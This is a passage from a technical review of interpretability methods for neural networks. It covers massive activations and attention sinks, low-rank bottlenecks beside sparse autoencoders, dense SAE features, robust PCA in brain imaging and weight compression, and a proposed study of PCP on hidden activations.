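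One likely use of massive activations is to create attention sinks. An attention head distributes weights over the current and earlier tokens, and the weights must add up to 1. Many heads put most of their weight on an uninformative token, called an attention sink, which is often the first token. This lets a head contribute little when its output would not be useful. Sun and colleagues explain that each block normalises a vector before using it, and a vector with a few enormous entries comes out almost the same whatever its other entries are. The heads can therefore attend to a nearly constant vector, which acts like one of the model's parameters.

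There is good evidence that models can work without massive activations, even though a trained model that has them can depend on them heavily. Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalisation. This did not hurt language modelling, and the attention sinks remained. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that massive activations do not form when the architecture supplies learnable bias parameters for attention.

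In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested another change to the architecture. The residual stream serves as both working memory and the source of the model's answer, and massive activations might be a workaround for that double role. Vemula therefore trained models with a working channel, which layers can overwrite, and an output channel, which they can only add to. By the end of training, predictions come from the output channel alone.

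The outliers appeared in the output channel too. The table gives results for models with 290 million parameters. "Size" is the average magnitude of the largest coordinate divided by that of the median coordinate. "Start-token concentration" is the main outlier's magnitude on the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens.

| Model | Size | Start-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 28.3 | 1.01 |
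| Standard, with normalised queries and keys in attention | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Separate output channel | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Separate output channel, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 |

Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier in whichever channel the answer is read from, which suggests that the outlier has a function. That may be right, but the model may simply have copied the outlier from the working channel to the output channel. The output channel accumulates a transformed copy of the working channel, the transformation is the identity when training starts, and the main outlier is in the same coordinate of both channels. "Rebuilds" also seems too strong because the standard model's outlier wasn't concentrated on the first token. Each configuration was trained only once, and all the models performed about equally well.

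A different kind of outlier helps to predict frequent words. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studies last-layer coordinates that are extreme on at least half of all inputs. Massive activations, in contrast, affect only a few tokens. Pythia-12B has 36 of these outlier coordinates among 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next word from 43.0% to 34.3% and made it predict a wider variety of words. When only those 36 were kept, the model predicted 195 different tokens over 50,000 texts and chose "the" about 15,000 times. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect. Five of the eight models behaved broadly like this, but in Gemma-9B and OPT-13B, removing the outlier coordinates barely changed accuracy.

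Dropping tokens can't fix these coordinates when most tokens are affected. Much of their size is a constant offset, which centring removes. Without centring, the first direction of an SVD would capture that offset. If such a coordinate still dominates after centring, dividing each column by its standard deviation will prevent this, but it will also give the coordinates that vary least as much weight as those that vary most.

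## Interventions and applications: splitting networks into a low-rank and a sparse part

Delisle and Tan set PC1 aside and trained a sparse autoencoder on what was left. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026) set aside 24 directions chosen by training. They suspect that activations contain a low-rank part that the model needs but that a sparse dictionary represents badly. Among modern methods, theirs most closely resembles robust PCA on activations. They tested it by removing parts of the activations from a running model.

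### A low-rank path beside a sparse autoencoder

Deng and colleagues add a small linear bottleneck next to an ordinary SAE. The bottleneck compresses each activation vector to r numbers and expands them again. Its output plus the SAE's output reconstructs the vector. Leaving out constant terms, the whole activation matrix becomes

X ≈ XAB + ZD

where A has r columns, B has r rows, and Z holds the SAE's sparse scores. XAB has rank r at most, so it corresponds to L in robust PCA, and ZD corresponds to S.

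PCP penalises the entries of S, so S has to be zero in most coordinates. In the bottleneck version, only Z has to be sparse, and ZD can be non-zero everywhere. Suppose a lone feature spreads evenly over all 2,304 residual-stream coordinates of Gemma-2-2B, the model in this study, and fires on one token in 1,000. By the 1/q rule, PCP keeps it in L. The bottleneck version can put it in the sparse part, using only one dictionary direction and one non-zero score each time the feature fires. Unlike PCP's objective, the bottleneck version's objective doesn't change when the coordinates rotate, because the bottleneck and the dictionary can rotate with them.

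In exchange, the method loses PCP's recovery guarantee. The training problem isn't convex, and the user has to choose r. As in PCP, the low-rank part also has no preferred axes, so training can determine a 24-dimensional space but not which 24 directions within it to label as components.

At layer 12, a bottleneck of rank 24, which set aside about 1% of the dimensions, reduced the number of dense features (SAE features active on a large share of tokens) by up to 84%. At equal sparsity, it also improved sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, so the SAE's features matched known concepts better. Both improvements appeared with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest scores across a batch of tokens, and with Matryoshka SAEs, which require increasingly large groups of features to each reconstruct the activations on their own.

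Deng and colleagues then removed different parts of the activations and measured the loss on next-token prediction:

| What they removed | Loss compared with normal |
|---|---|
| The low-rank part | 7.5 times |
| The 787 SAE features best aligned with it | 2.9 times |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8 times |

A loss 7.5 times the normal one is extreme. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a loss of ln(256,000), or about 12.5. If the normal loss is above 1.7, as one would expect for a model of this size on web text, the edited model did worse than uniform guessing, so it must have put high probability on wrong tokens. The model clearly can't work without these directions, but a model so far outside its normal range can fail for many reasons. Delisle and Tan's control, which replaces scores with their average at each position in the text, would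 show whether the model needs these values to vary with the text.

The gap between 7.5 and 2.8 is harder to explain, because the low-rank part spans almost the same space as the top 24 principal components. However, two 24-dimensional spaces can share 23 directions and differ completely in the last one, and the average squared cosine between them is still 0.96. A single direction that has little variance but that the model depends on heavily could therefore account for the whole gap. The bottleneck may also subtract something other than a projection, since AB is not constrained to be one.

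Removing the 787 features did less damage than removing the low-rank part, which suggests that the SAE spreads the same information over much of its dictionary. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions has about 1% of its squared length in any given 24-dimensional subspace, so the thousands of remaining features can still carry some of the signal.

The low-rank part seems to contain meaningful information too. Removing it lowered a classifier's accuracy from 98.7% to chance at identifying the topics of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. Removing 2,048 topic-related SAE features hardly changed the accuracy. Delisle and Tan found almost no topical information in PC1, so the topic is presumably encoded in the other low-rank directions. The drop is stronger evidence if the classifier was fitted after the removal, because it then fails only if the information is gone or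 no longer accessible. A classifier fitted beforehand can fail just because its inputs have shifted.

### Variance and importance to the model

The two removals of 24 directions are a good illustration of why variance is a poor measure of importance. Suppose we make a small edit along one direction and measure how far the model's predictions move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The divergence is about half the squared size of the edit times the sensitivity of the predictions along that direction. If we replace every score with the average score, the mean squared edit is the variance, so

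average change ≈ ½ × variance × sensitivity

as long as the sensitivity doesn't depend on the score. A direction with a variance of 100 and a sensitivity of 0.001 gives 0.05. A direction with a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 1 gives 0.5. PCA ranks the first direction far above the second, although removing the second changes the predictions ten times as much. The formula fails for large edits, including most of those in the table above, but PCA has the same blind spot there.

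The sensitivity depends on the later layers, and X contains no information about their weights. If two networks are identical up to this layer and differ afterwards, their activation matrices are the same. PCA, NMF, PCP and an SAE therefore each return the same components for both networks, even if only one network uses a given direction. These methods describe the activations, including patterns that the model may not use, such as the grass in photographs of St Bernards. Determining whether the model uses a component requires the later weights or an intervention.

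Sparsity doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose a layer represents an animal (cat or dog) and a setting (indoors or outdoors), with perpendicular unit directions for the four values. Every activation vector is the sum of one animal direction and one setting direction. A dictionary with the four original directions needs two active scores of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with one unit direction for each combination, such as "dog outdoors", needs a single score of 1.41. The combinations give fewer active scores and a smaller total, so a sparse autoencoder would learn them even if later layers only use the animal and the setting separately.

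PCA does better in this example. If 80% of the animals are cats, half the pictures are outdoors, and animal and setting are independent, the variance is 0.32 along the cat–dog contrast and 0.5 along the indoor–outdoor contrast. These contrasts are the two principal components, and they are exactly the variables that the later layers use. PCA works here because both variables are dense, signed and uncorrelated, the opposite of the fur and grass case.

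Barez and colleagues similarly object that much of the information of interest depends on the context or on the region of activation space, so PCA can't capture it from variance over the whole data set. The same objection applies to L in robust PCA, because L describes the whole matrix with one set of directions.

### Dense features in sparse autoencoders

The bottleneck makes sense only if part of the activations really is dense and low-rank. Dense features could instead be a by-product of how researchers train SAEs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives this some support. It describes SAEs on GPT-2 small that could use up to 512 features per token, in a layer with 768 coordinates. A limit that high does little to enforce sparsity, and an SAE can do well by learning the directions of greatest variance. Many features became dense once the limit reached about 256, and they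 seemed noticeably less interpretable.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features come from the activations or from the training of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They found the features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE that were active on more than 10% of tokens, removed the subspace spanned by those features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by equally many ordinary features, dense features appeared again. So at least in this layer, the density comes from the activations and not from the training.

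Most of the densest features came in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's scores can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a signed quantity that a single principal component could represent. One pair reconstructed most of PC1, but the other dense features had little of their length in the span of the top five components, so dense features do not simply reproduce PCA's leading components.

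Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain some of them:

- Position features follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Word-class features separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- Alphabet features, in the last layer, raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a certain letter.
- Entropy features affect how confident the model's prediction is, largely by changing the length of the activation vector before normalisation.

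Another group of features is harder to label because they can strongly affect the output without having a fixed meaning. They stay active over long passages and seem to mark whichever topic is current. In one text, a pair of these features separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. When the researchers steered the model with such a pair, a language model judged which end of the pair each continuation fitted. It found 2 to 5% of cases unclear with examples from the same text, but 53 to 80% with examples from other texts.

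More than half of the dense features remain unexplained. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features. They also warn that the SAE may find the right dense subspace but the wrong axes within it, a problem it shares with PCA and the bottleneck.

#### Error that a linear map can predict

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what SAEs fail to reconstruct. They fitted a linear map from the activation vector to the SAE's error, using 150,000 tokens, and tested it on another 97,000. On Gemma 2 models, the map explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They suggest giving SAEs a low-rank dense side channel, which is roughly what Deng and colleagues built.

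But error that a linear map can predict can also come from sparse features. Suppose an SAE lacks a sparse feature with unit direction y, perpendicular to all the others. The missing part of an activation vector x is (x·y)y, which is a linear function of x however rarely the feature fires. Engels and colleagues think that much of the predictable error consists of such unlearned features, because it shrinks as the dictionary grows while the unpredictable error stays about constant. They also trained new SAEs on each kind of error, and the results are consistent with this explanation. Features from the predictable part were about five percentage points more interpretable on an automated test. Their own model of activations includes a dense component, but they assume that it is not confined to a few dimensions. The study is therefore only weak evidence for a low-rank part.

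#### Features that change while their subspace stays

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different random seeds and checked whether each feature had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in the other runs. About 52% of the features recurred in nearly every run, and 10% in almost none. The unstable features still spanned much the same space each time. The leading singular directions of one run's unstable features explained another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own singular directions did.

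A synthetic test showed how this can happen, using 80 features with directions throughout a 32-dimensional space and 20 more that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane, but recovered its 20 features poorly. Each feature learned there recurred only about a quarter of the time.

These unstable features are not the same as the low-rank part that Deng and colleagues describe. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them hardly affects the model's predictions. Their space also has a high effective rank, 59 to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for the stable features. Some of that difference could be because there are fewer unstable directions.

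The stability measure may be the more useful result for interpretability. Automated explanation scores can be high even for an untrained network, but the share of stable features collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2.

#### Features with more than one dimension

When many related features lie in one plane, the plane itself may be the right unit to interpret. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) discuss the months of the year, which Mistral-7B represents on a ring. Moving an activation around the ring changes the model's probabilities for month names, so the model uses this structure.

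A standard SAE tends to split such a ring among many directions. If it can use only one direction at a time and its reconstruction error must stay below 5% of the ring's radius, each direction covers about 5.7 degrees, so the full circle takes 63 directions. If two can be active at a time, four directions are enough (two perpendicular axes and their opposites). An absolute-value penalty still favours more directions, because the penalty for a point halfway between two axes is 1.41 times the radius when the SAE uses the axes, but only equal to the radius when a single direction points straight at it.

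Dalili and Mahdavi replace single directions with small groups of directions, let only a few groups be active, and penalize the nuclear norm of each group. PCP applies the same norm to L, but here it keeps each group low-rank instead of the whole matrix. In one analysis of the units that respond to month names, the 12 leading features of a standard SAE supplied 28% of the total activation, while two groups in the new SAE supplied 67%. On GPT-2, the groups matched families of concepts better at the same budget but reconstructed the activations less accurately. For labelling, this seems a better use of low rank than one L for the whole layer, because each group has its own set of inputs on which it is active.

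#### What a sparsity penalty removes

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to lose spread-out variation. They model the activations of text that contains step-by-step reasoning as a cue with a fixed direction, such as the word "wait", plus a part that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next and spreads over m perpendicular directions.

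With their penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute scores, the best code moves every score towards zero by λ/2 and sets any smaller score to exactly zero. Let the cue have size 1, let the varied part have an average squared size of 1, and set λ to 0.2. The cue's score falls from 1 to 0.9, which keeps 81% of its squared size. A score in the varied part has a typical size of only 1/√m, so the same threshold does much more damage as m grows:

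| Directions in the varied part | Share of its squared size kept |
|---|---|
| 24 | 43% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 400 | 1.2% |

This happens even though the model's dictionary contains all the right directions. Ma and colleagues prove that the share kept falls exponentially with m. However, the argument offers little support for a rank-24 bottleneck. A low-rank path could hold a varied part with 24 dimensions, but it would lose most of one with 400, and the penalty harms the 400-dimensional part more.

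They also tested SAE features that appear to detect reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most strongly activating tokens into text without reasoning, and between 45% and 90% of the features responded. For the remaining features they examined, a language model wrote passages without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature tracked reasoning through all the tests. This is good evidence that the features detect cues, but it doesn't show that the model has a dense representation of reasoning that the SAE failed to capture, since the same results would appear if no such representation existed.

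### Robust PCA in brain imaging

Researchers have applied robust PCA to calcium imaging of real neurons, in which a fluorescent molecule makes neurons brighter when they fire. Resting neurons glow too, and a single spike raises the brightness by only 20 to 40%, so most of each image is background. The background hardly changes over time, so it has low rank. Few neurons are active at any moment, so their activity is sparse. L therefore holds the background, and S, which other applications may discard as corruption, holds the neural activity that the experiment is meant to measure.

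*Efficient Neural Network Approximation of Robust PCA for Automated Analysis* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2021) introduces a faster method for this purpose. It avoids the SVDs by setting L = WWᵀY, where Y is the video with one row per pixel and W has only a few columns, and training W to minimise the sum of the absolute values in S. On a 3.2-gigabyte video of a zebrafish brain, the method took 134 seconds on a GPU and 371 on a CPU, compared with 13,814 for a standard PCP program and 1,211 for the multiplier method of Lin and colleagues. The results looked nearly the same for all the methods. On a 21-gigabyte video, the PCP program and the multiplier method both exhausted the machine's 128 gigabytes of memory.

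To find individual neurons, Han and colleagues then set the negative entries of S to zero and ran NMF on the result. For a video of a mouse brain, they used a rank-1 L and eight NMF components. Each component was confined to a small area, as a neuron should be, while ordinary NMF on the original video gave blurred components that mixed signals. They got similar results for a zebrafish brain with 50 components. They judged the results by eye, without scoring them against a list of known neurons.

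This is the nearest robust PCA has come to success as an aid to interpretation, and all the components a person can recognise come from the sparse part, S. The conditions are unusually favourable because pixels are meaningful axes, each neuron covers few of them, and the background has a rank close to 1. A ReLU layer whose features each involve a few neurons might be similar. A residual stream has no such axes, and Delisle and Tan's reconstruction results suggest that its rank remains high even without PC1.

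### Robust PCA on weights and attention

Most uses of the split in artificial networks compress the weights. *OATS* (Zhang and Papyan, 2024) approximates each weight matrix W of a transformer by the sum of a low-rank matrix L and a sparse matrix S. It fixes the rank of L and the number of non-zero entries in S beforehand, then alternates between a truncated SVD of W − S and keeping the largest entries of W − L, rather than solving PCP's convex problem.

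Before the split, OATS multiplies the weights for each input coordinate by that coordinate's root mean square activation, so errors on coordinates with large activations count for more. With 40% of the parameters removed from the language model Phi-3 Mini, leaving out this scaling raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 11.5 to 18.3. At 50% compression, OATS scored 60.0% on MMLU, compared with 54.6% for the best competing method and 70.3% for the original model.

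A decomposition that compresses a network well may still be hard for a person to interpret. Zhang and Papyan's settings for Llama 3 at 50% compression split a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix into an L of rank 307 and an S in which 35% of the entries are non-zero. S then has 5.9 million non-zero weights, too many for anyone to inspect, and the 307 directions in L have the usual rotational ambiguity.

To see what each part does, they split compressed image transformers into one model with only the low-rank weights and another with only the sparse weights. They then drew heat maps with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate which image patches contribute to the output. The two models' maps highlighted different regions, in effect dividing the image between them. This suggests that the parts play different roles, but each map shows a model that lacks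 some of its weights. A transformer isn't linear, so the full model's behaviour is not the sum of the two. For example, if L contributes −1 to a ReLU neuron's input and S contributes 2, the neuron outputs 1 in the full model, 0 in the low-rank model and 2 in the sparse one.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Compression with Global Rank and Sparsity Optimization*, run PCP on each weight matrix. To choose which singular directions of L and which entries of S to keep, they give each one a probability of being kept and adjust these probabilities according to the compressed model's loss on a small set of texts. They argue that a fixed cutoff on singular values can discard medium-sized ones that matter. Variance and importance can likewise differ for activation components, which suggests ranking those components by their effect on the loss.

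Weights have one advantage for interpretation, which is that we can learn from them what a layer uses from its input X, and no analysis of X alone can show this. If the layer computes XW and W = L + S, where L has rank r, then XL depends on X only through the r directions that L responds to. Neither compression method includes a test of whether people or language models can name these directions.

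In *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (2024), Rachel Teo and Tan Nguyen proposed RPC-Attention, which performs the split as part of the network's own computation. They show that an attention layer can be understood as projecting its query vectors onto principal components of its key vectors, after a non-linear transformation. Replacing that step with a robust version based on PCP makes the layer less sensitive to corrupted inputs, and it improved results on image classification, image segmentation and language modelling. These results are not evidence that the components are easier to name.

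### The missing test on hidden activations

No published study appears to have run PCP on a network's hidden activations and scored the resulting components for interpretability. Engels and colleagues mention robust PCA as a way to separate sparse from dense structure, but don't use it because it doesn't directly give them an autoencoder. Deng and colleagues' bottleneck is related, but its sparse part is a learned dictionary, so we can't assume its results apply to PCP.

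Limited computing power is no longer a good reason for the gap. With a sample of 100,000 tokens, each of PCP's matrices would take 1.6 gigabytes of memory, and a current graphics processor could easily run several hundred iterations.

A useful study would include a ReLU layer and a residual stream, because PCP's dependence on the axes should matter differently in the two. It would need these comparisons:

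| Comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Components of L and ordinary PCA | whether the split helps at all |
| Components of L and PCA without large-norm tokens | whether PCP improves on a simple filter |
| NMF on the positive part of S and NMF on X | whether the features people can name end up in S |
| PCP before and after a random rotation of the coordinates | how much the result depends on the axes |
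| A trained network and an untrained copy | how much of the score comes from the input alone |

The ReLU half of the study could reuse the matching test by Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, which already has human scores for PCA, k-means and NMF on the final feature map of ResNet50. The method should have the same number of components as the others, and participants should see both ends of any signed component. For a language model, sparse probing could replace human raters. Replacing a component's score with its average at each position would test whether the model uses that component. Since λ determines which features go to S, the study should repeat every test with several values, say from half to four times the recommended one.

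In theory, the components of L in a residual stream should be about as readable as those of PCA with the extreme tokens removed, because PCP protects against outliers but does not address rotation. If L's components were clearly more readable, that would be surprising and a good reason to do the extra computation. S in a ReLU layer is more promising, because rare features that involve few neurons should collect there, and NMF could separate them as it does mouse neurons.
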